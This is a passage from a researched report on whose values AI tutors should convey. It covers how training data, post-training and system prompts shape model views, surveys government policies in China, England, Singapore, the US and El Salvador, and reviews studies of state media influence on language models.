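# Whose values should an AI tutor convey: one state-endorsed framework or pluralistic value education?

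## What does it mean for an AI tutor to convey values?

An AI tutor is a conversational computer system that explains material to pupils, asks them questions and gives feedback on their work. Most current tutors run on a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text by training on a very large body of writing. The same system that helps with algebra will also answer a pupil who asks whether abortion is wrong, whether an empire did more harm than good, or whether God exists. Somebody has to decide how it answers such questions. A government could require every school's tutor to teach one set of values as correct. A school could want a tutor that sets out several reasonable views and helps pupils weigh them. Parents could also make the choice. In this report, "state-endorsed" describes a policy and is not a criticism, since democracies as well as authoritarian states endorse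 values in their schools.

*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) recounts that before language models, the makers of tutoring systems such as AutoTutor had to write every teaching strategy and feedback rule by hand. In principle, anyone could read those rules to see what values the program taught. Today a developer can produce a fluent tutor from a single prompt, and several tutors, including Khanmigo from the nonprofit Khan Academy, reach millions of students. Nobody wrote their individual answers in advance. *Bidirectional Human–AI Alignment in Education for Trustworthy Learning Environments* (Shen, 2025) separates tutors from software that marks tests and from assistants that help teachers plan lessons. A tutor talks directly to the child, while the output of those other tools usually goes through an adult first.

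### Where a tutor's answers take shape

What a pupil reads on the screen depends on the text the model learned from, the later training that taught it how to behave, the product's standing instructions, and the material and filters a school adds.

The training text comes mostly from the web, and its leanings carry over into a model's answers. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) sampled the training data of three open models. Most documents had no political content, but among those that did, left-leaning ones outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by a factor of about 1.7 to 6.3. Across eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, the stances in the data correlated strongly with the stances in the models' answers (r = 0.88).

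A correlation across eight issues cannot establish what causes what. An experiment in *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. The researchers gave an open model, Llama 2, extra training on Chinese news articles that the government had scripted. After 6,400 articles, the retrained model's Chinese-language answers were more favourable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the retrained model answered no and cited the "people's democracy". Training on other Chinese text shifted the answers in the same direction, but less.

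This can happen without any official targeting language models, because state media is plentiful and free to copy. Developers can also shape this layer on purpose. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how a model's developers filtered Russian state propaganda out of its training text. They reasoned that Russian law suppresses rival views on some subjects, leaving only one view of those subjects on the web.

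Post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model how to respond to people, can lead the same starting model to express quite different views. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained one small Llama model on two popular sets of example conversations, neither intended to teach a view on immigration, and then asked both versions about immigration. Training on real chats between people and a chatbot raised the probability of a neutral answer by 0.38. Training on a synthetic set of task instructions barely changed that probability, but raised the probability of a pro-immigration answer by 0.15.

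The mix of opinions in the training data matters too, and models can exaggerate it. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) took survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, give different majority answers. They built eleven training sets, raising one group's share of the answers from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points, and measured how often the trained model sided with that group, as a share of all the times it sided with either. A model that copied its data would score 70% after training on a 70% share. On questions whose substance the training had covered, the scores were generally further from 50% than the shares in the data. Smaller models that learned from the larger one also picked up its leanings, even when their training material contained no explicit opinion questions. A supplier that builds a cheap tutor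 this way could inherit views that nobody at the company chose.

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer or school gives the model and that pupils normally do not see. It can name a value directly, as in an example from *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) that tells the model it values "stimulation", defined as excitement, novelty and challenge. This works fairly well. In *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models* (2025), a prompt that named a value raised the score for replies in line with that value from 0.57 to 0.83. The gains were larger for security and achievement than for conformity.

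What such instructions can change depends on the company behind the model. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) ranks the company's hard rules above instructions from developers and users. Within safety limits, developers may change tone, depth and even point of view. Objectivity is a default that only an explicit instruction can override. OpenAI promises never to use system messages to compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT, but that promise does not cover a tutor that another firm builds on the same model.

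The school is the last to shape the tutor and has the least influence over it. It can supply textbook chapters or a scheme of work for the tutor to draw on, and it can adjust filters. England's *Generative AI: product safety standards* (2026), government guidance for suppliers and schools, calls for products to block harmful or inappropriate content and to adjust the blocking to a pupil's age and needs. This requires value judgments, such as whether a twelve-year-old's question about sexuality or a massacre is inappropriate. A ministry or school that controls only the prompt and the filter is steering a model that already favours some values over others.

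### Three ways of conveying values

Value-laden content is anything a tutor says that expresses or presupposes a judgement about what is good, right, fair or admirable. Bhatia and colleagues contrast a factual question, "What is the current immigration rate?", with one that calls for a judgement, "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" Much of what a tutor says is harder to classify.

An AI tutor conveys values most plainly when it teaches an explicit moral or civic lesson. It might take a class through a story about a boy who finds a wallet, ask what he owes its owner, and then explain why honesty matters. Enthusiasts expect more such lessons. *Cognifying Education* (Gorsky and Levin, 2025), an openly optimistic overview, lists ethics and morality among seven areas in which AI could have a large effect on education. Everyone involved knows that the lesson is about values, so a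 parent who disagrees with it can identify what they object to.

Values also come up in ordinary subjects, wherever the material is disputed. If a pupil revising the Second World War asks whether the atomic bombing of Hiroshima was necessary, the tutor can give casualty figures and dates, but a full answer also requires a view on what a government may do to civilians to end a war. In science, the warming of the climate is a finding, but who should pay to slow it is a question of values. A pupil reading *Huckleberry Finn* may ask whether Huck does wrong when he helps Jim escape. Even a tutor that keeps to facts has to choose among them. Pike (2023), in *A Contractualist Approach to Politicized Education*, points out that no teacher can teach every fact, so choosing which ones are important enough to teach may itself shape a pupil's attitudes.

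Incidental signals are the hardest to notice. Educationists call them the hidden curriculum, meaning the lessons, often unintended, that pupils absorb from the way a school treats them. A tutor sends such signals through what it praises, refuses to discuss and uses as an example. A mathematics exercise on percentages might ask for a trader's profit on a resold concert ticket, or for the share of a wage that a family gives to charity. The arithmetic is the same, but each version presents a different practice as normal. Arunasalam and Celik (2025), in *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks*, looked for values such as environmentalism, charity and diversity in how language models handle everyday requests, and found that the models often differed from people and from one another. A school that chooses a supplier may therefore also be choosing which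 values its pupils absorb, whether or not it means to.

An AI tutor can also unintentionally convey expectations of pupils. Rubel and Goidel (2026), in *ChatGPT's pedagogical approach and the potential for hidden curriculum*, had ChatGPT-4 write 45 lesson plans on probability for eighth-graders. Plans for a school described as successful included additional mathematical concepts and more advanced technology, while plans for a "struggling" school included more monitoring, reinforcement exercises and emotional support. The plans were written for teachers by a model that is now old, so they show what can happen in mathematics but do not measure what today's tutors do.

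A tutor also conveys values through its manner toward a pupil. Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, had GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from late 2025, choose between pairs of teaching scenarios more than 100,000 times. Its choices were almost perfectly consistent, and they favoured emotional responsiveness. Human experts disagree about how an AI should provide emotional support. Of the seventeen who answered a question on this, one wanted the AI to comfort pupils directly, eight wanted it to recognise stress and refer the pupil to a person, and eight thought it depended on the situation. The model might behave differently with an upset child than it does when choosing between written scenarios. Still, the result gives some reason to think that a model has a position even without special instructions.

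### Endorsement, pluralism and their neighbours

An endorsed framework is a set of values that a public authority has adopted and requires schools to convey as correct. Pluralistic value education presents several reasonable moral views and teaches pupils to assess them. Critics sometimes treat this as a refusal to hold any view, so it helps to compare how each approach handles the same question.

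Suppose a pupil asks whether it is wrong to eat meat. If an endorsed framework covers the question, a tutor that follows it gives the framework's answer and reasons. A pluralistic tutor explains the argument from animal suffering, the religious and cultural traditions that permit or restrict meat, and the case that farmers make. It then asks which of these the pupil finds weakest and points out any contradiction in her own argument. A relativist tutor replies that no view is better than another and that whatever she feels is right for her. A silent tutor declines to answer and suggests she ask an adult. Unlike the relativist tutor, the pluralistic tutor assumes that some arguments are better than others. Silence is not neutral, because a refusal can suggest that the question is shameful or dangerous, and the pupil may ask elsewhere.

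The values a state endorses can range from a civic minimum to a comprehensive doctrine. A civic minimum is the few values, such as tolerance and respect for law, that people are said to need in order to share a political life. A comprehensive doctrine is a full view of how to live, whether religious or secular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civic Education* contrasts classical liberals, who wanted governments to make modest demands on citizens, with civic republicans, who regard active political participation as part of a good life. A tutor that tells pupils to obey the law and tolerate their neighbours' religion stays near the minimum, while one that teaches them that a life without public service is a lesser life goes well beyond it. Two people who both support "an endorsed framework" may therefore want very different things, and many pluralists would accept the civic minimum.

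The content of a lesson is separate from how it is taught. Directive teaching aims to persuade pupils that a particular view is correct, while nondirective teaching sets out views and reasons without steering pupils to a conclusion. Directive teaching can be respectable. For example, a teacher who argues that slavery was wrong, gives reasons and answers objections is directing her pupils but also treating them as people who can think. Indoctrination, by contrast, bypasses pupils' reason, so that they hold the beliefs they are taught regardless of evidence or argument.

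The French philosopher Condorcet drew much the same distinction in 1791, in a passage that Pike quotes. Condorcet thought schools should teach the constitution as a fact. He objected to telling citizens "This is what you must adore and believe", because people taught that way lose the ability to judge the constitution and improve it. Pike adds that children tend to accept what educators tell them, so even a scrupulously fair lesson can leave a child with a dogma. The same applies to AI tutors, which can indoctrinate even when their designers have good intentions.

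Indoctrination damages autonomy, the ability to examine one's own values critically and revise them. A pupil can exercise autonomy and still keep what she learned at home or at school, for example by examining her family's religion and deciding to stay in it. A tutor can weaken this ability without promoting any doctrine, simply by doing the pupil's thinking for her. *SafeTutors* (2026), which proposes a way to test tutors for harm, includes the risk that a tutor suppresses pupils' judgement, skill in argument and awareness of how they think.

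Reasonable disagreement, finally, is disagreement that persists among informed people who reason carefully and in good faith. Disputes over the moral status of animals probably qualify, unlike disputes over the shape of the earth. A small example is Autenrieth's study, in which 23 experts rated 48 principles for AI in teaching and failed to agree on 19. After the organisers showed them the group's ratings and reworded some of the contested items, 87.8% of the individual ratings did not change. People also disagree about which moral questions belong in this category.

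### What differs from a textbook or a human teacher

Schools conveyed values long before they had computers, so anyone arguing about AI tutors needs to explain what has changed. Three features stand out, though how much each matters is still debatable.

A single AI tutor can reach every pupil, and any leaning in a widely used model appears in every classroom that uses it. A child meets dozens of teachers with different opinions over a school career, and one teacher's odd view affects a few hundred children. A compulsory national textbook has a similar reach to an AI tutor, though, so scale alone does not make AI tutors new.

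An AI tutor's conversations are tailored to each child and hidden from classmates, and usually from parents. A parent can read a textbook, and thirty classmates hear what a teacher says, but a tutor may put the same point differently to each child, using information about that child's mistakes and interests. Under the English standards, products should record prompts and responses and alert staff to harmful content or signs that a child is at risk, so the school and the supplier may hold a full record of each conversation. If someone reads that record, a tutor could be easier to inspect than a teacher in a classroom.

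A textbook gives every pupil the same text, but an AI tutor's answers vary because a language model picks its words partly at random, and small changes in a question can change the reply. To measure a model's stance on a single political statement, Ceron and colleagues collected 30 answers to each of 72 wordings. Waight and colleagues found that commercial models gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Two pupils in the same class could therefore form different impressions of the same government if one of them types in her home language. Human teachers are also inconsistent, but a head teacher can ask them to explain their answers.

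### Who might decide

Long before companies sold AI tutors, philosophers of education argued over who should choose the values that pupils learn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists parents, teachers, children, the local community and levels of government as candidates, and notes that the answer may differ for five-year-olds and college students. For an AI tutor, the main candidates are the state, the school, the company that sells it, the parent and the pupil.

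The state can claim a mandate from voters, but it can also use schools to entrench whoever holds power. Schools know their pupils but control little of the technology. Parents have a special responsibility for their own child, but this does not obviously extend to the tutor that other children use. Pupils will live with the values, but the youngest are the least able to choose them.

The company is the newest party on the list and has the weakest claim to authority over children's values, but post-training gives it a great deal of practical control over what the tutor conveys. OpenAI concedes that greater intelligence will not remove the problem of choosing between values, since intelligence alone does not determine which trade-offs a model should make. If no one else decides which values the tutor conveys, pupils will get the company's defaults.

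## How do governments shape what AI says in schools?

A government can influence what an AI tutor tells pupils in several ways. It can regulate what any AI system may say to the public, or let schools choose from a list of approved tools. It can tie a tool to the national curriculum by building the tool itself or requiring suppliers to work from approved material. As a large customer, it can write conditions into its contracts. It can also use the news media it controls to change the text that AI companies use for training.

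Rules on output mostly specify what a supplier's model must not produce. An approved list determines which products reach a classroom, and outsiders may never learn why one product was included and another was not. Alignment with a curriculum specifies what the tutor should teach, so it comes closest to a fully endorsed framework. Contract conditions bind only the companies that sell to that buyer, though a company that uses one model for all its customers may change it for everyone. Influence through training text requires no law and is not confined to one country.

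China uses most of these methods at once. It is also unusually easy for outsiders to study, because the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated the main education documents into English.

### China's rules for AI that talks to the public

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) cover any service that generates text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Article 4 requires providers and users to "uphold the Core Socialist Values". The Communist Party's official list has twelve: prosperity, democracy, civility, harmony, freedom, equality, justice, the rule of law, patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendship. Most of these words could also appear in a British primary school's list of values, so readers can infer little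 from the list alone about what a chatbot will say.

The same article's prohibitions, which are more informative, cover content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system, harms the nation's image, or undermines national unity and social stability, as well as terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity and false information. Suppliers therefore have strong reasons to make their products refuse questions about Taiwan's status or the Tiananmen protests of 1989, or give the official answer. The article also requires measures against discrimination by ethnicity, faith, sex and other characteristics, a rule that many democracies share.

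The rules cover training as well as output. A provider that discovers illegal content has to stop generating it, correct the model with further training and report the matter to the authorities. Services that could shape public opinion need a security assessment. Inspectors can ask a company to explain where its training data came from and what rules its staff followed when labelling it. The Standardization Administration of China's newer *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which took effect in November 2025, adds detail on good practice, such as keeping personal information out of training data. CSET doubts that the authorities can enforce the document's stricter measures, given how fiercely Chinese AI companies compete and how quickly they replace their models.

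Whether these rules cover a school's AI tutor depends on who runs it. The 2023 measures exempt educational institutions that develop and use generative AI without offering it to the public. The rules clearly cover a commercial homework app, but they may not cover a system that a university builds for a few partner schools, leaving a gap for education policy to fill.

In April 2026, China issued further rules on AI companions, which largely do not cover tutors. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins' briefing *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the rules exclude learning and education services because these do not involve continuing emotional interaction. That reasoning is weak for some tutors. The education ministry itself suggests that pupils might confide in an AI assistant about anxiety over their studies, and a tutor used this way every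 evening starts to resemble a companion. If the rules did apply to tutors, they would require parental controls and time limits for children, and ban content that contradicts socialist core values or promotes "historical nihilism", the party's term for accounts of the past that undermine its own.

### China's plans for AI in schools

The Chinese Ministry of Education's *Strengthening Artificial Intelligence Education in Primary and Secondary Schools* (2024), a notice to local education departments, sets the goal of offering AI education in practically all schools by 2030. Its first requirement is a political one, to maintain "the correct direction" so that the next generation carries on the party's cause. But the notice is mainly about lessons on AI. It covers laboratories, teacher training and rural schools, and gives little guidance on what a chatbot should tell a pupil.

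The Chinese Ministry of Education's *Guide to Using Generative Artificial Intelligence in Primary and Secondary Schools* (2025) opens with a section on "guiding ideology", which names Xi Jinping Thought on Socialism with Chinese Characteristics for a New Era. One of the guide's five principles is a "value-guided approach", which requires schools to keep the use of generative AI "correct in direction, healthy in content, and positive in orientation". The guide does not define "correct", so a supplier or head teacher would have to work out its meaning from the party documents that the opening section cites.

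For a nine-year-old, the age limits probably matter more than the ideology. Primary pupils may not use open-ended generation on their own, although their teachers may use it as a classroom aid. Middle-school pupils may analyze the logic of generated text to some extent, and high-school pupils may explore the principles behind the technology. A child who never uses a chatbot alone gets no unsupervised answers about God or history, whatever values those answers would convey. The ministry bases the limit on children's stage of development, and a parent in a democracy might want the same limit for that reason.

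The guide also tells local education departments to create and update a "whitelist" of the generative AI tools that schools can use. Its only criteria for inclusion are general demands for data security and ethical review. Provinces and cities may therefore exercise much of the control over values when they choose which tools to list.

In one of the guide's examples, a tool conveys particular values directly. Younger pupils use software that generates picture books and talk to virtual characters that draw on traditional culture and "revolutionary culture", meaning the stories and heroes of the Communist Party's rise. The child meets these values through a friendly character in a story, with no obvious cue that this is a political lesson. The example also seems to conflict with the ban on independent open-ended use, unless the characters keep to fixed material or an adult is present.

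Teachers may not use AI directly to answer pupils' questions, yet the guide recommends "digital teachers" that answer individual questions in regions short of staff. The ministry seems to want a human teacher to oversee what AI tells pupils where it can afford one. If so, pupils in the poorest schools will depend most on the values the AI conveys.

Parts of the guide would please a pluralist. It tells pupils to use generative AI critically, to develop independent thinking, and not to let a machine replace their own perspective. It also tells administrators to "avoid bias in training data that could marginalize the viewpoints of minority groups". That instruction appears in a passage on lesson plans and exercises for remote areas, next to a call for content that reflects regional cultural diversity, so it most likely concerns the customs and perspectives of ethnic and regional minorities.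 Nothing in the passage suggests that it protects political dissent.

The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and politics, is skeptical of the talk of critical thinking. Citing the Patriotic Education Law of 2023, it argues that the main obstacle to independent thought in Chinese schools is the demand for political loyalty, which long predates AI. This is too broad as a criticism of the whole system, since a pupil can learn to spot a flawed proof or a badly sourced claim about the climate without touching party history. It is much stronger for value-laden content, where the pupil is expected to question the AI's answer but not the framework behind it. The group also notes that the guide is neither a law nor a regulation, so schools may follow it loosely.

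The government's plans became more ambitious in April 2026. The Chinese Ministry of Education's *"AI + Education" Action Plan* (2026), issued with four other government bodies, calls for large models made specifically for "ideological and political education", the Chinese term for teaching the party's theory, patriotism and civic morality. This education is meant to be immersive and available at all times. The plan also calls for national collections of training text, with ideological and political education among the priority areas, and for state-organised development of models for each stage of schooling. Those models are to have stronger "value alignment" and undergo a security review meant to ensure that their output is positive and healthy.

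These measures would give the state a role in almost every stage of shaping a tutor's answers. It would choose much of the training text, influence post-training and inspect the result. The plan also emphasizes avoiding duplicated effort, and fewer models would mean fewer differences between classrooms.

The 2026 plan lists intentions and does not establish that a model for ideological education is in use or that it persuades anyone. There is some reason to expect results, since researchers found that an earlier reform of China's politics textbooks changed students' views. The plan also includes sharing education models with other countries in several languages. A government that accepted such a model would import another state's choices about values along with lessons in subjects such as mathematics.

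The newest document uses "values" more narrowly. On 30 November 2026, the ministry published a framework for pupils' AI literacy. Global Times' *China's Ministry of Education releases AI literacy framework* (2026) describes it as twelve indicators in four areas: values, knowledge, skills and thinking. The two indicators under values are putting people first and sustainable development, as 唐 and 刘 (2026) reported in *教育部印发《中小学生人工智能素养框架（2026年版）》* for the newspaper Guangming Daily. A foreign reader might instead expect party doctrine from a headline about "correct values" in Chinese schools.

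Putting people first means that humans keep control of the technology. 张's newspaper article *人工智能素养框架发布 第一条为何强调“以人为本”* (2026) quotes the framework as requiring people to make the final decisions on important matters and take responsibility for them. Pupils should understand that AI cannot replace human thought, judgement and choice. Sustainable development covers the effects of AI on fairness, the environment and later generations. In 微言教育's interview *中小学应当培养学生具备哪些人工智能素养？* (2026), a ministry official said that pupils should not treat a model's output as authoritative.

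Most of this could appear in a European curriculum, and it would give a pupil who applied it consistently grounds for doubting even a state-approved tutor. But the same official says that pupils should judge generated content against their knowledge, the facts and "value criteria", and those criteria could reintroduce the party's framework. The official also presents the document as a way of carrying out the party leadership's strategy.

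Schools will have to take the framework seriously because local authorities must include AI literacy in their assessments of schools and pupils, as Xinhua reports in *China incorporates students' AI literacy into education quality assessment* (2026). 唐 and 刘 add that the assessments should cover pupils' values as well as their knowledge, and use practical tasks instead of written tests. The ministry has warned schools against turning the framework into another exam. Values are also harder to assess than skills, since a pupil who wants a good mark can give the expected answer.

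Reports from classrooms suggest that teachers still do most of the teaching about values. Xinhua's *China's AI classroom revolution takes root* (2026) describes a Beijing secondary school where an AI system analyses pupils' homework and quizzes, then drafts questions at different levels for teachers to check. One teacher used it to prepare a lesson on citizens' rights and responsibilities, with cases about privacy in smart homes and fake news made by AI. The school's vice principal said AI cannot replace teachers in "providing values-based guidance". Xinhua is the state news agency and picked a showcase school, so the article is not evidence of what happens in a typical one. It does suggest that this system influences values mainly through the material it gives teachers, and less through private conversations with pupils.

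### England's two duties

Democracies also require schools to promote values. English law requires schools both to promote values and to stay impartial on politics, and these duties are more compatible than they might seem.

The Education Act 1996 forbids state-maintained schools from promoting partisan political views when teaching any subject. When political issues come up, schools must take reasonable steps to offer pupils a balanced presentation of opposing views. Similar rules apply to private schools and to academies, which are state-funded schools outside local authority control.

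Government policy requires schools to promote "fundamental British values": democracy, the rule of law, individual liberty, and mutual respect and tolerance of those with different faiths and beliefs. The government first used this list in its 2011 strategy against terrorism and told schools to promote it actively in 2014. The list is a state-endorsed framework, but it is also close to a civic minimum, because a devout Catholic and a committed atheist can both accept it without giving up their view of how to live.

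Together, the duties require teachers to treat some questions as settled and others as open. A teacher can tell a pupil that people should be free to change their religion, but should present both sides of whether Britain should abolish the monarchy. In its 2022 guidance on impartiality, the education department drew this line for some hard cases and told schools to be clear that racism has no place in society. Many questions fall near the line. Individual liberty is a required value, for example, but political parties disagree about how far it extends to protest, assisted dying or wearing religious dress.

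A 2007 court case suggests how the law might treat an AI tutor. A school governor challenged the government's decision to send schools Al Gore's climate film *An Inconvenient Truth*. The High Court found that the film promoted partisan political views, but allowed schools to show it with guidance that gave teachers context and pointed out where Gore departed from mainstream science. The judge also held that balance meant fair and dispassionate treatment, not equal time for every view. A school can therefore use one-sided material as long as the teaching around it is fair. That is easier to arrange for a film shown in a classroom than for a tutor that talks to one child at home.

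The 1996 Act makes schools and the authorities above them responsible, but places no equivalent duty on the company that makes the tutor. A head teacher could therefore have to answer for a model whose training she cannot inspect and most of whose replies she has never seen. If suppliers record conversations, as England's product safety standards for generative AI recommend, she could at least check those records.

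### Singapore builds its own tools

Singapore's education ministry decides both what values schools should teach and how the AI tools on its online learning platform behave. It writes the character and citizenship curriculum, which names six core values: respect, responsibility, resilience, integrity, care and harmony. It also runs the platform, called the Student Learning Space, for schools across the country. The platform's AI tools adapt mathematics practice to a pupil's progress and give feedback on English writing and short answers.

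This gives Singapore a more direct route to an aligned tutor than England has, but the ministry may not have taken it. Feedback on a pupil's grammar requires few explicit moral judgements, and a tool's system prompt does not necessarily mention harmony just because the curriculum names it as a value. A ministry may also own the platform without owning the model. If its tool relies on a commercial language model, the tool starts with that model's leanings.

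"Harmony" describes a practical need for a small country with several religions and ethnic groups, but the word will worry some readers because a state can use it to discourage criticism. Singapore's curriculum does cover disputed topics. In early 2024, schools taught lessons on the Israel-Hamas war, and the ministry agreed to revise the material after some parents objected to how it presented the war. Parents could complain because the lessons used a common set of slides, and complaining would have been harder if an AI tutor had worded its answer differently for each child.

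### The US order on neutral AI

In July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", means giving accurate answers and admitting uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", means being a nonpartisan tool that does not distort its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". The order's main example of a dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, a set of policies on race, sex and related matters that American conservatives widely oppose.

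The neutrality rule names one side's ideas as the threat, a political choice that critics can easily object to. The requirement itself is more even-handed. It bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asked for them or can readily find out about them. A supplier can show compliance partly by disclosing, for example, its system prompt. So a tutor that follows a particular set of values might pass if it is open about them and fail if it hides them.

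The order does not apply to ordinary American schools. It governs purchases by federal agencies, while states and local school districts buy the software for public schools, and longstanding federal law bars federal officials from directing what those schools teach. The likely exceptions are schools that the federal government runs itself, such as those for military families, because federal agencies buy their tools. Other schools could be affected only indirectly. If a company changes a model to win federal contracts and sells the same model to a maker of AI tutors, those tutors will include the change. The company could instead keep a separate version for the government, which would leave pupils unaffected.

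The 2025 order gives American parents no new say over an AI tutor. Parents who object to what a public school teaches can challenge it in other ways, including by bringing constitutional claims about religious upbringing against schools and districts. The Supreme Court has recently strengthened those claims.

### El Salvador's agreement with xAI

El Salvador has handed more of the task to a company. In December 2025, its government and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, announced that they would bring xAI's chatbot Grok to more than 5,000 public schools and over a million pupils within two years. They described Grok as a tutor that would adapt to each pupil and follow the national curriculum, and they promised better learning. They also said they would develop methods and datasets for the responsible use of AI in classrooms.

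An announcement of this kind identifies the supplier and the intended scale, but not how many pupils use the system or which version they use. This one also named no set of values that Grok should convey. "Curriculum-aligned" might mean that Grok teaches fractions in the right school year, or that it presents the country's civil war, or the current government's mass arrests of suspected gang members, in an approved way. A parent who opposes the government would care far more about the second meaning.

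Grok's record makes the gap more serious. Waight and colleagues cite it as an example of direct control by a developer, noting that xAI acknowledged a change to the chatbot's software had steered it towards a particular political topic. People across the world were using Grok in public and noticed quickly, but pupils working alone might not. Any country that buys a tutor from a single company needs to know who can change the tutor's standing instructions and whether the school system is told when someone does.

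### Influence through training text

None of the policies so far would stop a model from learning a government's view of itself from the web. In work published in Nature in 2026, Waight and colleagues examined this route in six studies, five of them about China.

In the first study, the researchers looked for state-coordinated text, which is text the Chinese state scripted or selected. They collected about 531,000 newspaper articles that they could trace to government scripts and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training language models, for documents that shared long runs of words with those articles. Over 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese documents.

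That share amounts to about 41 times as many documents as come from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share was much higher, with between 3.28% and 23.98% matching, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, because other people copy and repost official writing. A developer who tried to remove state media by blocking official websites would therefore miss most of it.

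Commercial companies keep their training data secret, so an open collection cannot show what they use. The second study instead tested their models for traces of the state-coordinated text. The researchers gave models the first ten words of twenty-word phrases typical of that text and checked whether the models could supply the rest. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, at least as high a rate as for common phrases from the Chinese web, so they had probably seen the material in training. But a model can remember a phrase without adopting its point of view, and neither study tested how the text affects a model's answers.

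The third study, in which researchers retrained Llama 2, provides the clearest causal evidence. Training on as few as 6,400 government-scripted articles shifted the model's answers in Chinese in the government's favour. The researchers trained other copies of the model on either state-controlled news that the government had not scripted, matched by date and topic, or a random sample of Chinese web pages, and both had a smaller effect.

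The comparison with matched news makes this result persuasive. The scripted articles had a greater effect than ordinary coverage of the same events, so exposure to Chinese news, or to Chinese politics as a subject, can't explain the whole result. But Llama 2 is a small, old model that had been trained on little Chinese text, so it was probably easier to shift than a large one. Adding a batch of articles after the main training is also different from mixing them into a vast body of text from the beginning. The researchers call the experiment an imperfect approximation of the test they would have liked to run.

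The fourth study asked a commercial model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, the same political questions about China in Chinese and in English. Human raters compared the answers without knowing which language each question had been asked in. In 75.3% of cases, they judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable to China. The fifth study found the same tendency with questions that real people had asked, taken from chatbot logs and two Chinese question-and-answer sites, Baidu Zhidao and Zhihu.

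Because these two studies keep the question the same and change only the language, they can show that asking in Chinese leads to a more favourable answer, but not that state media is the reason. People who write in Chinese may view China more favourably than people who write in English, even without government involvement.

The sixth study tested whether the pattern holds elsewhere. It covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of one language, so that answers in that language would draw largely on text from that country. The researchers put 6,051 prompts to commercial models and compared the answers with each country's press freedom score. Models gave answers more favourable to governments when prompted in the languages of countries with less press freedom.

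This comparison is correlational. Countries with a controlled press also tend to differ in wealth, in how much text they put online and in how willing people are to criticise leaders in writing, and any of these might explain part of the pattern. The researchers acknowledge that no single study settles the matter, but they argue that state control of the media fits all six results better than any rival explanation. The evidence supports them on the direction of the effect, because the training experiment makes the mechanism credible, but the size of the effect in a current commercial model is unknown.

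Although GPT-3.5 is old, the results held when Waight and colleagues repeated the memorisation test, the comparison of Chinese with English and the 37-country comparison on the newest models available at publication. They did not repeat the training experiment, so the strongest causal evidence still comes from the oldest kind of model.

The effects of regulation and training text are hard to separate in Chinese companies' models. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* considers whether such models answer differently because companies obey the rules or because the models learned from different text. The state also influences the training text, because decades of censorship have changed what people write online in Chinese. A company could follow no government instructions and still train its model on text that leaves out much of what the government dislikes.

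For schools, the language of a lesson can therefore matter as much as the choice of supplier. A ministry in a country with a controlled press could buy a foreign AI tutor, give it no political instructions and still get answers that favour the government. A school in a democracy that checked its tutor only in English would miss the same slant in answers given in a pupil's home language.

The 37-country comparison is of little use for understanding some of the countries discussed above. Most Spanish speakers live outside El Salvador, and English speakers are spread across many countries, so neither language meets the 70% condition. A small state that shares its language with many others has less influence over the text in that language, even if it controls its own newspapers. A government in that position that wants a tutor to favour it will probably have to use instructions, contracts or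 approved material, which are all easier to trace.

Waight and colleagues worry that governments, which have so far influenced models mostly without intending to, will now see a reason to do it deliberately. China already plans to shape its own education models with national text collections on ideological and political education. If those collections became freely available, companies elsewhere could end up training on them too.

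## Do values taught by a school or a chatbot last?

Pupils may not adopt the values that governments put into textbooks and AI tutors, or keep them after leaving school, though those governments assume they will. Pupils forget much of what they revise for exams, and a teenager who recognises a lesson as propaganda can learn it for the test and believe the opposite. If taught values faded within weeks, it would matter much less who chose them.

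### China's new politics textbooks

The clearest evidence that a school curriculum can change beliefs comes from China and long predates the country's current plans for AI in schools. Between 2004 and 2010, almost every province replaced its senior high school textbooks, including those for politics. The education ministry wanted schooling to "form in students a correct worldview". In *Curriculum and ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) compared the old and new politics textbooks and tested whether the change had affected students.

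The new books were about a fifth longer in total, but the word "democracy" appeared 282 times instead of 11, and "election" 120 times instead of 2. "Democracy" here meant the party's own version, in which citizens take part in politics under its leadership. New passages stressed that the government follows the law, warned that unregulated markets cause waste and inequality, praised the unity of China's ethnic groups, and told pupils to protect the environment.

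Students who used the new books could differ from those who used the old ones for other reasons, such as being younger or coming from richer provinces. Cantoni and colleagues addressed this with a difference-in-differences comparison based on the timing of the reform. Each province gave the new books only to pupils starting senior high school, so two year groups in the same province, one year apart, learned politics from different books. In other provinces, the same two year groups used the same books, either old or new. Suppose trust in the government is 0.3 points higher in the younger group in provinces that switched, and 0.1 points higher in provinces that did not. The 0.1 points probably reflect something that affected the whole country, so the researchers would attribute the other 0.2 to the textbooks.

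The researchers applied it to four year groups from 29 provinces at once, using an equation of this form:

*answer = province's baseline + year group's baseline + β × new textbooks + individual variation*

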